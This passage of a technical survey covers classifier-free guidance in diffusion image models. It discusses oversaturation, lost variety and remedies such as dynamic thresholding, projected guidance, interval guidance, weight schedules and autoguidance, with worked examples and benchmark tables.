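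Their experiments partly support this. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, guided samples swung out and came back at large weights, and the best-looking results came at w = 4, the largest weight they tried that showed no swing. On ImageNet, with a classifier guiding an unconditional model, they saw no swing even at w = 25, but some pixel values fell outside the valid range. The images seemed best at w = 5, the largest weight that kept all pixels in range. Out-of-range pixels prove that a sample has left the data distribution, but not whether the network's errors or the sampler caused it to leave.

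### Samplers that aim at the tilted distribution

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the sampler by running many samples, called particles, side by side. Each particle has an importance weight that compensates for the difference between how often the sampler produces such samples and how often the target would. At intervals, the program copies particles with high importance weights and drops those with low ones. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues derive the importance weight for CFG in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025). Its logarithm grows at a rate proportional to w(w − 1) times the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional score functions. CFG already computes both functions, so the correction needs no extra network runs per particle. With exact score functions, the result approaches the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows.

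The number of particles needed can be impractically large. Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interacting particle guidance for sampling reward-tilted generative priors*, ran 256 particles on a 256-dimensional Gaussian mixture with a known answer. Without resampling (copying some particles and dropping others), the effective number of particles fell to between one and three. Resampling at every step equalized the importance weights, but the error in the mean was still 3.7, compared with 0.84 for their own method, in which the particles exert forces on one another and need no importance weights. They tested that method on filling in missing parts of images and inferring protein structures, so the results provide little evidence about strong text guidance.

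Skreta and colleagues had the same problem with Stable Diffusion XL, using prompts that asked for two objects in different colours. The exact correction produced nearly identical images across a batch, so they ran 64 particles for every image they kept. They also tried reducing the importance weights and resampling during only part of the process, which gives varied images but no longer targets the tilted distribution exactly.

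| Method | w | CLIP score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Exact correction | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Reduced correction | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

GenEval checks for the requested objects and colours, and ImageReward predicts human preference. The gains are encouraging, but the comparison covers only eight prompts, and the inexact version did best. The corrected samplers also used a lower guidance weight and far more computation.

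The sampler of Moufad and colleagues needs no particles because it uses guidance at low noise, where the mismatch disappears. It first generates an image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds a moderate amount of noise and removes it with guidance. In a Gaussian example, the remaining error in the variance is proportional to the square of the added noise level. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, with the smaller of two models, FID improved from 2.30 under ordinary CFG to 1.78, precision from 0.61 to 0.64 and recall from 0.57 to 0.59. But guidance restricted to a middle range of noise levels, which is not designed to sample the tilted distribution, reached an FID of 1.71 and a recall of 0.61. The improvement may therefore come from leaving out guidance at high noise rather than from getting closer to the target. The weights were also only 2 to 2.3, well below those at which images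 visibly break down.

Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, estimate how much of the departure from the ordinary conditional distribution a perfect sampler could avoid. They measure the departure by KL divergence, and alignment by the average log-probability that CFG's implicit classifier assigns to the condition. The tilted distribution has the lowest possible divergence for its alignment, for the same reason that it maximizes the objective J. On DiT-XL/2's zebra class, the CFG sampler's divergence was above this minimum at every weight they tested, so part of it is avoidable.

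The minimum divergence also rises with alignment, and more steeply as the weight grows. At weight w, it rises by w − 1 units per unit of alignment. Exact sampling would not prevent this rise or restore the variety lost to tilting. Viewers may not see all of this as damage, because moving away from a learned conditional distribution can also remove its broken images. None of these experiments compares verified exact samples with ordinary guided ones at weights where a large image model's samples visibly degrade.

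## Oversaturation and loss of variety under classifier-free guidance

At w = 1, a large text-to-image model produces varied pictures that are often blurry and lack detail. Raising the weight makes them sharper. In the examples that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated with Stable Diffusion XL, it also makes the colours too strong and the pictures for one prompt more alike. They observe that guidance at high noise levels draws the samples towards a handful of "template images" per prompt. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) also reports harsh contrast, simplified compositions and misspelt words on signs. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) reports that larger weights still cause colour saturation in video generated by newer models.

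*Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) measures how saturation changes with guidance weight in SiT-XL, which generates images from ImageNet class labels, and in Stable Diffusion 3. Saturation here is the average colour purity of the pixels, from 0 for grey to 1 for pure colour.

| Model | w | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
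| SiT-XL | 3 | 18.29 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| SiT-XL | 7 | 28.14 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| SiT-XL | 10 | 28.64 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 5 | 37.56 | not measured | 0.39 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10 | 34.92 | not measured | 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 15 | 59.30 | not measured | 0.48 |

On SiT-XL, precision rose from 0.75 to 0.81 over the same range, so the images stayed near real ones while covering much less of their variety. On Stable Diffusion 3, FID was slightly better at w = 10 than at w = 5, although the colours were already stronger. Absolute FID values depend heavily on the set-up, so only comparisons within one study are informative. For Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, Song and Lai report an FID of 112.68, while Sadat and colleagues report 26.29.

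### Dynamic thresholding in Imagen

Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) gave an early diagnosis in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the paper on Google's Imagen. They noticed that large guidance weights pushed the model's estimate of the clean image outside the range of −1 to 1, where all training pixel values lie. The sampler feeds the result back into the network at each step, so the error can grow, and sampling sometimes diverges.

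Static thresholding, which clips every value to the valid range of −1 to 1, prevented blank images but still left oversaturated ones with little detail. Dynamic thresholding worked better. At each step, it takes a high percentile s of the absolute pixel values. If s exceeds 1, it clips the values to the range from −s to s and divides them all by s. Suppose four pixels have the values 1.5, 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3, and s is 1.5. Static thresholding gives 1, 1, 0.6 and −0.3, so the two brightest pixels become identical. Dynamic thresholding keeps them distinct, giving 1, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2.

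Saharia and colleagues found that this improved realism and the match to the caption, especially at very large weights. It is harder to apply to models like Stable Diffusion, because they denoise a compressed representation of the image whose values have no fixed limits. Sadat and colleagues also found that it tends to produce images that lack detail.

### The parallel part of the update

Dividing by s helps if guidance has multiplied the whole picture by too large a number. Sadat and colleagues showed that part of the guidance update does exactly that. Write Δ for D_cond − D_uncond. The guided estimate is then

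D = D_cond + (w − 1)·Δ

They split Δ into a part parallel to D_cond and a part orthogonal to it. The parallel part is

Δ∥ = (⟨Δ, D_cond⟩ / ‖D_cond‖²)·D_cond

where ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies matching entries of a and b and adds up the products. The orthogonal part, Δ⊥, is whatever remains. Since Δ∥ is a multiple of D_cond, adding it only scales the conditional estimate up or down.

Take an image with two pixels, a conditional estimate of (0.6, 0.2) and an unconditional one of (0.3, 0.3). The difference Δ is (0.3, −0.1). Its product with D_cond is 0.16 and ‖D_cond‖² is 0.40, so Δ∥ is 0.4 times D_cond, or (0.24, 0.08), and Δ⊥ is (0.06, −0.18). At w = 4, each part enters three times:

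| Update applied | Guided estimate |
|---|---|
| Both parts (ordinary CFG) | (1.50, −0.10) |
| Parallel part only | (1.32, 0.44) |
| Orthogonal part only | (0.78, −0.34) |

The parallel part multiplies both pixels by 2.2, which adds contrast without changing the pattern and pushes the first pixel out of range. The orthogonal part changes how the two pixels relate to each other, and here it stays within range.

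This multiplier tends to exceed 1 because the unconditional estimate is an average. With exact denoisers, it is the average of the conditional estimates over the labels that could go with the noisy image, so over real images with noise added, the average of ⟨Δ, D_cond⟩ equals the average of ‖Δ‖², which is never negative. The unconditional estimate is greyer because it averages over more possibilities, and guidance makes the picture more vivid by moving away from it.

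Sadat and colleagues found that the parallel part alone raised saturation and barely changed the quality of unguided images, while the orthogonal part alone improved quality without oversaturating. The split has to use the clean estimate, because projecting onto the predicted noise gave almost the same images as ordinary CFG. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) finds a similar pattern in autoguidance, which uses a weaker model in place of the unconditional one. The parallel part of the autoguidance update was 50–60% as long as the full update, and removing it raised the largest usable weight from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3.

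The extension is modest because the orthogonal part also lengthens the estimate. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length without the parallel part is √(‖D_cond‖² + (w − 1)²·‖Δ⊥‖²), which grows almost in proportion to w once w is large. In the two-pixel example, the estimate leaves the valid range at w = 2.3 under ordinary CFG and at w = 7.7 with the orthogonal part alone.

### Adaptive projected guidance

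Adaptive projected guidance (APG), which Sadat and colleagues built on this split, therefore combines projection with two other changes to Δ. At each step, it makes all three before multiplying Δ by w − 1.

First, it subtracts a share of the earlier updates from the current one, a technique called reverse momentum. The running update is m ← Δ + β·m, with a negative β such as −0.75. If Δ points the same way at every step, m settles at Δ/1.75, or 57% of Δ. In that direction, w = 4 then has the same effect as w = 2.7.

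Next, the program shrinks the update to a fixed length r if it is longer than that. With r = 2.5, it halves an update of length 5. Finally, the program removes the parallel part of the update, or keeps a small fraction of that part if the user wants more vivid colours.

Sadat and colleagues switched off one component at a time on EDM2-S, another ImageNet model, at w = 4.

| Method | FID | Recall | Saturation |
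|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CFG | 10.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| APG | 6.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| APG without projection | 6.63 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| APG without rescaling | 7.93 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| APG without reverse momentum | 6.85 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

Precision was 0.85 with both ordinary CFG and full APG, so APG did not gain variety by producing worse images. In a separate test on ImageNet, a classifier recognised the intended class in 96% of APG images and 97% of CFG images. APG's extra arithmetic adds less than half a millisecond to each step on Stable Diffusion XL, where the network takes about 130 milliseconds.

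The table complicates the claim that the parallel part is mainly responsible for saturation. Rescaling and reverse momentum lower saturation from 0.46 to 0.37 without any projection, and adding projection lowers it by only another 0.04. Rescaling and reverse momentum shrink the parallel part along with the rest of the guidance update, so this result does not refute the claim, but limiting the update's overall size evidently matters at least as much as choosing its direction.

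The benefit of APG also varies between studies. Sadat and colleagues report that it lowered saturation by 0.06 to 0.13 across five models, but in Song and Lai's main comparison, also on five models, it lowered saturation by only 0.01 to 0.03. Song and Lai used 20 steps and default settings throughout, while Sadat and colleagues chose the radius r separately for each model, from 2.5 to 15. On EDM2-S, r = 10 worked no better than no limit, so an unsuitable radius could explain part of the gap.

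### Small pushes that add up

Song and Lai explain oversaturation in terms of spatial frequency. The low-frequency part of an image is its smooth variation over large areas, such as the overall colour of a sky, and the high-frequency part is its edges and fine texture. When they set the high-frequency part of both network outputs to zero, the images lost detail but remained oversaturated. Setting the low-frequency part to zero in regions where it changed little from one step to the next relieved the oversaturation. Doing so in fast-changing regions did not, and sometimes ruined the image.

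One explanation for oversaturation is that small pushes in a constant direction accumulate. A pixel that starts at 0.5 and receives a push of 0.01, multiplied by a guidance weight of w = 10, at each of 20 steps ends at 2.5. Pushes that alternate in sign mostly cancel. This calculation is a simplification because the network takes the altered image as input at every step, so later pushes can change in response.

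The resulting method, LF-CFG, halves the low-frequency guidance wherever it changes slowly. On SiT-XL at w = 7, it improved recall from 0.54 to 0.68 and lowered saturation from 0.43 to 0.37, while APG reached 0.59 and 0.41. But its success does not clearly support the explanation. In the zeroing experiments, a region counted as slow-changing if its rate of change was more than one standard deviation below the mean. With that threshold, LF-CFG left saturation on Stable Diffusion 3 at 0.44 for w = 10, the same as ordinary CFG. It reached 0.37 with thresholds of one, two and three standard deviations above the mean. If rates of change are normally distributed, even the lowest of these thresholds covers 84% of the image, so the method comes close to weakening low-frequency guidance everywhere. Song and Lai acknowledge that weakening this guidance can remove useful information, because the low-frequency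 signal also helps to remove noise.

The two explanations overlap more than they conflict. At high noise the conditional estimate is blurry, so any component of the guidance parallel to it is mostly low-frequency. Reverse momentum weakens guidance that stays in the same direction from step to step, the same guidance that Song and Lai blame for oversaturation.

### Damage without a classifier to attack

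Every remedy so far corrects a guided estimate that is too large or too one-sided, and none depends on a classifier having made a mistake. Ho and Salimans argue that CFG steps cannot be a gradient attack on a classifier, but CFG samples still degrade at large weights. In their experiments on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, FID worsened from 2.43 at w = 1.3 to 21.53 at w = 5, and they remarked on the saturated colours at w = 4. If they are right about CFG steps, such attacks cannot be the only cause of degradation at large weights.

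Large sampling steps are another possible cause. *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) treats oversaturation in one-step generation as a numerical solver error. Changing one coefficient in the update gave a better FID than ordinary CFG in all nine settings of a CIFAR-10 test. Solver error may well matter for fast samplers, but it cannot explain Ho and Salimans' result, because increasing their number of steps from 256 to 1,024 only changed the FID at w = 5 from 21.53 to 21.45.

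The damage also does not require a badly trained network, as the earlier calculations with exact denoisers showed. Sadat and colleagues saw the same drift and loss of variety at a high weight with two Gaussian classes in 500 dimensions. The implicit classifier in this example is perfect, so there are no classifier errors to exploit, and the damage comes from extrapolating beyond the conditional estimate.

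Oversaturation is a different failure from exploiting a scorer, in which the rating rises because the scorer is wrong about some outputs, while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. An oversaturated image of a castle is still recognisable, and dividing its pixel values by a suitable number makes it look better. Rescaling can't turn a patch of meaningless texture into a castle, even if a classifier labels it "castle".

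Still, Ho and Salimans' argument does not prove that CFG is immune to exploitation. A direction can lead towards images that the implicit classifier overrates even if it is not the gradient of any function. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a possible example in *Images Speak Louder Than Scores*. ImageNet's espresso-maker class contains a few blurry, low-quality photographs, and with CFG the model produced images in this style far more often than such photographs occur in the training data. This resembles the takeover by a small overrated region, although they did not measure how the implicit classifier rated those images.

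Errors in the learned score functions can also become more harmful under guidance without any overrating. Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, study the part of the error that, in ordinary sampling, moves samples around without immediately changing their distribution. Stirring an evenly mixed liquid similarly moves its particles but leaves the concentration the same. Guided samples have a different distribution, so the same motion can raise probability in some places and lower it in others. For a class of Gaussian mixtures with a deterministic sampler, they prove that the error activated this way eventually outweighs the rest of the learned error as w grows. In examples on CIFAR-10, filtering it out seemed to preserve the structure of objects under strong guidance, but the evidence is only visual.

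### Why measures disagree on the best weight

Ho and Salimans obtained their best FID at w = 1.1 or 1.3, depending on image size, and their best Inception Scores at around w = 5, the largest weight they tried. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the best FID for EDM2-S at w = 1.4 and the best FD-DINOv2 at w = 1.9. Text-to-image models usually run at several times these values.

Small weights give better FID scores because FID penalises lost variety even when every image is flawless. For a single feature, FID equals the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have a standard deviation of 1 and the generated ones 0.5, the penalty is 0.25, the same as for shifting the mean by half a standard deviation. Someone who wants one good picture won't notice the lost variety, but Ho and Salimans point out that it can matter in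 deployed systems, where parts of the data may already be underrepresented.

Large weights do not always score best when images are judged individually. Shao and colleagues used Q-Align, a model that scores the quality of single images, to rate images of espresso makers generated by DiT-XL/2. The average score was 2.03 at w = 1, peaked at 2.12 at w = 1.3 and fell to 1.54 at w = 5, compared with 2.77 for real photographs. The result covers one class, with 50 images per weight, chosen because DiT-XL/2 handles it badly.

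Models trained on people's choices between pictures, by contrast, tend to favour higher guidance weights. *Guidance Matters* (2026) examines several of these models, including HPS v2, on Stable Diffusion XL. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", the HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 at w = 5.5 to 32.60 at w = 20, although the image had visibly started to degrade. The paper attributes the rise to a closer match with the prompt and to a preference for vivid colours that the models learned from human choices. The scores are only predicted preferences, so they do not establish that people would pick the image at w = 20.

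The bias can make a new guidance method look better than it is. *Guidance Matters* therefore calculates how far each method moves along the plain CFG direction and compares it with plain CFG at the corresponding weight. On a large prompt set, CFG++ beat plain CFG at w = 5.5 in 83% of HPS v2 comparisons, but in 66% when plain CFG used w = 9.08, the effective weight of CFG++. APG, which removes the saturation that HPS v2 appears to reward, won only 18% of HPS v2 comparisons at w = 5.5, but 51% on an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt.

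## Guiding only at middle noise levels

Ordinary CFG multiplies the difference D_cond − D_uncond by the same weight at every step, but the difference changes greatly during generation. At the highest noise levels, it is roughly the gap between the average of the training images that fit the label and the average of all training images, which can be large. At low noise, the two estimates are nearly equal, so the weight has little effect.

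In the earlier data set, which contains only −1 and +1, the conditional estimate for the label +1 is always 1 and the unconditional estimate is tanh(x/σ²). At w = 6, the guided estimate is therefore 6 − 5·tanh(x/σ²). For x = 1 it is 6.0 at σ = 80, 4.8 at σ = 2, 2.2 at σ = 1 and 1.003 at σ = 0.5, although the only possible answer is 1. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (Peng and Ma, 2026) derives the general rule for flow-matching models, which learn the velocity that carries noise to data along straight lines. If the data are centred on zero, the guided estimate at pure noise is w times the class average.

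Images take shape roughly from coarse to fine, so an error at high noise affects the layout and overall colours. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that guidance at middle noise levels gives crisper pictures by making the sampler settle more firmly on one set of features, and that guidance at low noise levels is largely unnecessary.

### The one-dimensional experiment

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues isolated the harm caused by guidance in a one-dimensional example where they could calculate both denoisers exactly. The requested class has two clusters. With w = 6 at every noise level, the sampling paths move far outside the data early on, and almost all of them end in the same cluster. When guidance is off at high noise, the samples form both clusters in the right places. Turning it off at low noise as well changes little.

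The cluster disappears because guidance starts pushing samples before the two clusters are distinguishable. At high noise, the conditional estimate lies between the clusters, and guidance moves every sample past that estimate, away from the unconditional average. By the time the noise is low enough for the clusters to be distinct, nearly all samples are on the same side.

Peng and Ma found a milder version in two dimensions, with eight equal clusters on a circle. When the condition allowed three neighbouring clusters, each should have received a third of the samples. At w = 3, CFG put 69% in the middle cluster and 16% in each of the other two.

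The one-dimensional example uses exact denoisers, so ordinary conditional sampling is already correct and guidance can only do harm. The example explains why guidance should be off at high noise but not why it helps at middle noise levels. In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025) suggest that guidance corrects errors in the trained conditional network, since a weight above 1 often brings samples closer to the real distribution.

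### The interval rule

The remedy from Kynkäänniemi and colleagues is to use two limits, σ_lo and σ_hi:

w(σ) = w if σ_lo < σ ≤ σ_hi, and 1 otherwise

Outside the interval, the sampler uses only the conditional estimate, so it skips one of the two network runs. The limits have to fall between steps, because numerical solvers rely on the direction changing smoothly within a step. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, limiting guidance to the interval improved the best FID of each of the three models tested.

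| Model | FID, all steps | w, all steps | FID, interval | w, interval | Guided σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.4 | 1.68 | 2.1 | 0.28–2.90 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.2 | 1.40 | 2.0 | 0.19–1.61 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 1.5 | 2.40 | 2.5 | 0.34–1.02 |

The result for EDM2-XXL was a record for this benchmark at the time. Its sampler runs the first 17 of 32 steps without guidance, the next 6 with it and the last 9 without it. The sum of w − 1 over all steps is 6.4 with the constant weight and 6.0 with the interval, so the total guidance is similar but is applied in about a fifth of the steps. For DiT-XL/2, which uses guidance in 75 of 250 steps, the sum falls from 125 to 112.5. For EDM2-S, it falls from 12.8 to 7.7.

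Most of the improvement comes from more varied samples. Limiting guidance to an interval raises recall at nearly the same precision and makes FID depend much less on the exact weight. The best interval depends on the measure. For EDM2-XXL, FD-DINOv2 improved from 33.09 to 29.16, but the best interval for this measure was at higher noise levels than for FID, from σ = 0.60 to 5.00, with w = 2.9.

On Stable Diffusion XL, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the settings by eye, using w = 16 for σ between 0.28 and 5.42, which covers half the steps. The images kept the composition and most of the colour balance of weakly guided ones but had more detail, and sampling was over 20% faster. Raising σ_hi simplified the layouts and oversaturated the colours, while lowering it too far made the pictures cluttered and bland. Very large weights caused oversaturation even when guidance was limited to the interval.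 The image-quality findings come from visual comparisons without a user study, so they are weaker evidence than the ImageNet measurements.

### Finding the interval

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried to find the interval by switching guidance on or off at one step at a time and measuring the effect, but this consistently underestimated the harm. They conclude that the damage builds up over consecutive steps, as it does in the one-dimensional example, where many small pushes carry a sample out of the data.

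To find the interval in practice, the user first sets σ_lo to zero and looks for the best σ_hi, then keeps that value and raises σ_lo. This works because the lower limit has only a weak and predictable effect. For a first pass, the user can calculate FID from 5,000 images instead of 50,000. Changing the number of steps does not require a new search, since the interval for EDM2-S stayed the same with 16, 32 and 64 steps.

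### Weights that change gradually

An interval switches guidance on and off abruptly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried reducing the weight smoothly towards both ends, but this gave no further improvement. Wang, Dufour and colleagues (2024) reach a different conclusion in *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers*. They compared six schedules with the same total guidance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Schedules that increased the weight during generation beat a constant weight, and schedules that decreased it did worse.

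The same held for text-to-image models. In a user study with sets of nine images, over 60% of participants found the images from rising schedules more realistic and better matched to the prompt, and about 80% found them more varied. Setting a minimum weight improved the results further. On Stable Diffusion XL, a linear schedule with a tuned minimum reached an FID of 18.2, compared with 24.9 for constant guidance. But the best minimum differed between Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, so the minimum has to be tuned for each model.

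Wang and colleagues agree that early guidance should be weak, but they argue against removing it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching guidance off at the start worked better than a constant weight but worse than a rising schedule. Too little early guidance produced people with three legs and animals with five. This is consistent with the cluttered pictures that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw when σ_hi was too low.

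Studies disagree about guidance at the end of generation partly because they define the end differently. When Wang and colleagues removed guidance from the last 30% of steps, FID worsened from 16.78 to 19.18. Increasing guidance by half over the same steps improved FID to 16.24. On Stable Diffusion 1.5's standard noise schedule, however, those steps begin at σ ≈ 0.8, well inside the interval that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues guide on Stable Diffusion XL. The last 10% begin at σ ≈ 0.34, close to that interval's lower limit of 0.28. Removing guidance from only the last 10% still raised FID to 17.61, so low-noise guidance seems to have helped somewhat on this model.

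### Learned and adaptive weights

Galashov and colleagues trained a small network to choose the weight from the condition and the noise level. Training adds noise to a real image, takes one guided step back to a lower noise level, and compares the result with the same image noised directly to that level. The network learns weights that make the two match, an objective that does not inherently favour middle noise levels.

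On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, the learned weights exceeded 1 over about the same range of noise levels as the best hand-tuned interval. FID was 2.40 with a constant weight, 2.11 with the interval and 1.99 with learned weights. The weights also varied by class, with no extra guidance for prairie chickens and strong guidance over a wider range for paintbrushes. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the best hand-tuned interval extended down to the lowest noise levels, so guidance was best left off only at high noise levels.

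Pokle and colleagues tested the interval on two flow-matching text-to-image models. These are their results for the larger one, with the two scores multiplied by 100:

| Guidance | FID | CLIP score | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (w = 1) | 24.30 | 27.90 | 25.88 |
| Constant, w = 8.5 | 31.11 | 30.63 | 28.50 |
| Interval, w = 16 | 24.95 | 30.42 | 28.43 |
| Rising with a minimum | 27.14 | 30.55 | 28.38 |
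| Learned by Pokle and colleagues | 31.70 | 30.68 | 28.56 |

The interval result holds for FID, where the interval removes nearly all of the penalty of strong guidance, and it worsens the other two measures only slightly. The interval is also wide. It leaves out only the first and last tenths of the path from noise to data, so guidance applies for σ between about 0.11 and 9. The learned weights have the highest CLIP score, but Pokle and colleagues included that score in the training objective. HPS v2 tends to give higher scores to strong guidance, so the learned weights' slightly higher HPS v2 score is not good evidence against the interval.

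In earlier flow-matching results from Galashov and colleagues, the performance of learned guidance weights depended heavily on the objective. Without a CLIP reward, the learned weights gave an FID of 18.01 and a CLIP score of 29.5. With the reward, the FID was 28.37 and the CLIP score was 30.6, close to the values for constant guidance.

Peng and Ma adapt the weight to each sample without training. At each step they use the largest weight, up to the one the user chose, that keeps the guided clean estimate at most 5 or 10% longer than the conditional one. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the conditional estimate is (0.6, 0.2) and the difference is (0.3, −0.1), a 10% limit reduces w from 4 to 1.24. The limit mostly lowers the weight early, when the difference is large, and stops doing so as the two estimates converge.

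On Stable Diffusion 3.5 at w = 9, with only 10 network evaluations, this limit improved FID from 40.83 to 25.61 and raised the CLIP score from 30.49 to 31.78. APG did about as well, with an FID of 25.88 and a CLIP score of 31.72. Peng and Ma did not compare their method with a fixed interval, so it is unclear how much adapting to each sample helps.

Other methods change the early steps or vary the weight by image position, or by sample and noise level. *CFG-Zero* (Fan and Zheng, 2025) sets the velocity to zero for the first few steps of flow-matching models, so the sample stays still instead of moving along the conditional path, as it would with w = 1. Combined with a second correction, this improved on ordinary CFG for Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux. *TrajCFG* (2026) varies the weight between positions in the image. For guidance by a weaker model, *Guiding a diffusion model with itself using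 sliding windows* (Adaloglou, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) shows that the ideal weight depends on both the sample and the noise level.

### External scorers

All of this evidence comes from CFG, where the difference between two denoisers fades at low noise. The gradient of an external scorer need not fade. In the earlier example with a standard normal prior and the rating r(x) = x, the one-step clean estimate is x/(1 + σ²), so guiding with its rating adds w/(1 + σ²) to the score function. The result is

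−(x − w)/(1 + σ²)

which is exactly the score function of the tilted distribution with noise added. A constant weight is correct at every noise level here. Guiding only between σ = 0.28 and 5.42 would move the mean by 0.78·w instead of w, and raising the weight by 28% would make up for it. For this scorer, the interval brings no benefit beyond fewer gradient evaluations.

Real scorers differ from this example in ways that could favour guiding late. For example, a scorer trained on clean images gives unreliable gradients at high noise, where the clean estimate is blurry. The most direct evidence comes from Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon (2026), *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models*. They guide with the gradient of a loss computed on the one-step clean estimate, and use 30 examples to learn a separate weight for each step.

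The best schedule depended on the task. For restoring photographs, it rose towards the end of generation, putting the most weight at low noise, where CFG needs the least. When a large square was missing from a face, the perceptual distance to the original after 100 steps was 0.341 with a constant weight, 0.463 with a falling one, 0.146 with a rising one and 0.141 with the learned schedule. For reconstructing solutions of the Helmholtz equation from about 3% of the values, a falling schedule was better than a rising one. The error was 12% with the falling schedule, 38% with the rising one and 10% with the learned one.

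Most of these losses compare the output with known measurements, so they are poor substitutes for a learned rating. The exception is a face-recognition network that steers generation towards the person in a reference photograph. With 100 steps, replacing a constant weight with the learned schedule reduced the distance to that identity from 0.376 to 0.324 and improved FID from 73.60 to 71.33. However, the identity distance is the guiding network's own rating, the FID gain comes from only 100 test images, and the comparison did not include guidance only at middle noise levels.

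Choosing the schedule by the scorer's rating also creates a new way to exploit the scorer. When Barthakur and colleagues trained a 100-step schedule for increasing image resolution, the perceptual distance to the true images eventually began to rise, even though training was still minimising the loss. Stopping early or penalising large weights prevented this.

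## Guiding with a weaker version of the same model

CFG does harm at high noise because its two denoisers estimate different things. Autoguidance avoids this mismatch. Karras and colleagues keep the CFG formula but replace the unconditional estimate with that of a weaker model that receives the same condition:

D = w·D_strong + (1 − w)·D_weak

The weaker model learns the same task from the same data, but it is smaller, less trained, or both. At w = 1 the sampler uses only the strong model. Above 1, it moves past the strong model's estimate, away from the weak model's. Unlike CFG, the method also works for unconditional generation.

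### Why the difference points towards the data

Autoguidance grew out of an explanation of why CFG improves image quality as well as the match with the label. Karras and colleagues attribute the excess spread of trained diffusion models to limited capacity combined with the training objective. They compare this objective to maximum-likelihood fitting, which severely penalises a model for giving a training example almost no probability. The model therefore covers rare kinds of images that it has not learned to generate well, and unguided sampling sometimes produces them.

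The unconditional denoiser has to cover every class at once, usually with a small share of the training, so it fits the data less well. EDM2-S reaches an FID of 2.56 on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels with labels, but this worsens to 11.67 without them.

Guidance adds w − 1 times the gradient of this log-ratio to the strong model's score function:

log [p_strong(x; σ) / p_weak(x; σ)]

If the weak model spreads its probability more widely than the strong model, its density falls more slowly with distance from the data. The ratio of the strong model's density to the weak model's is then highest near the data, and its gradient points towards the data.

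Suppose the data have variance 1, the strong model has learned a normal distribution with variance 1.2, and the weak model has learned one with variance 1.5, all centred on 0. Without noise, the gradient of the log-ratio is −x/1.2 + x/1.5 = −x/6, which points towards the centre and grows with distance from it. By the same calculation as in the earlier Gaussian example, the deterministic sampler produces a variance of 1.2^w·1.5^(1−w). This is 1.2 at w = 1, almost 1 at w = 1.8, and 0.61 at w = 4, so a moderate weight removes the excess spread, but a large one makes the samples less varied than the data.

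Karras and colleagues demonstrated the effect on two-dimensional data with two classes, each shaped like a thin tree with repeatedly dividing branches. Unguided samples from a small network often fell between the branches. CFG at w = 4 removed these outliers but also emptied whole branches, because it pushed samples away from the other class. Autoguidance used a weak network with half as many features per layer and an eighth of the training steps. At w = 3, it moved samples close to the branches without systematically emptying any of them.

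A simpler way to concentrate samples is to lengthen every score vector by the same factor. In this experiment, a factor of 1.4 concentrated the samples but left the outer branches empty. Lengthening pulls samples towards high density everywhere, even where the model is already accurate, whereas guiding with a weaker model has a large effect only where the two models' fits differ. On images, lengthening the score vectors tends to reduce variety, oversimplify details and make textures monotonous.

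*Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a difference in quality also matters in CFG. They trained a small ImageNet model with two random seeds and used a much larger model as a stand-in for the exact denoiser. Above σ ≈ 5, the CFG difference was almost entirely label information, and guiding there worsened FID. Below σ ≈ 3, the difference was smaller than the model's own error, and guiding improved FID by 4–10%. The share of the difference that changed with the seed, and so could not be label information, rose from 17% to 42%. The rest mixes label information with errors common to both runs, so the experiment does not fully separate label information from error.

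### Results on ImageNet

Karras and colleagues tuned each method separately for FID. The last row has no CFG results because the model has no labels.

| Model | Unguided | CFG | CFG in an interval | Autoguidance | w for autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 512 pixels | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 2.10 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512 pixels | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 2.05 |
| EDM2-S, 64 pixels | 1.58 | 1.48 | not reported | 1.01 | 1.70 |
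| EDM2-S, 512 pixels, no labels | 11.67 | – | – | 3.86 | 2.85 |

The FID scores of 1.25 and 1.01 were records in 2024. For EDM2-S at 512 pixels, the best weak model was one size smaller and had a sixteenth of the training. Reducing the training mattered more than reducing the size. A full-size weak model with less training gave an FID of 1.51, while a smaller one with full training gave 2.13.

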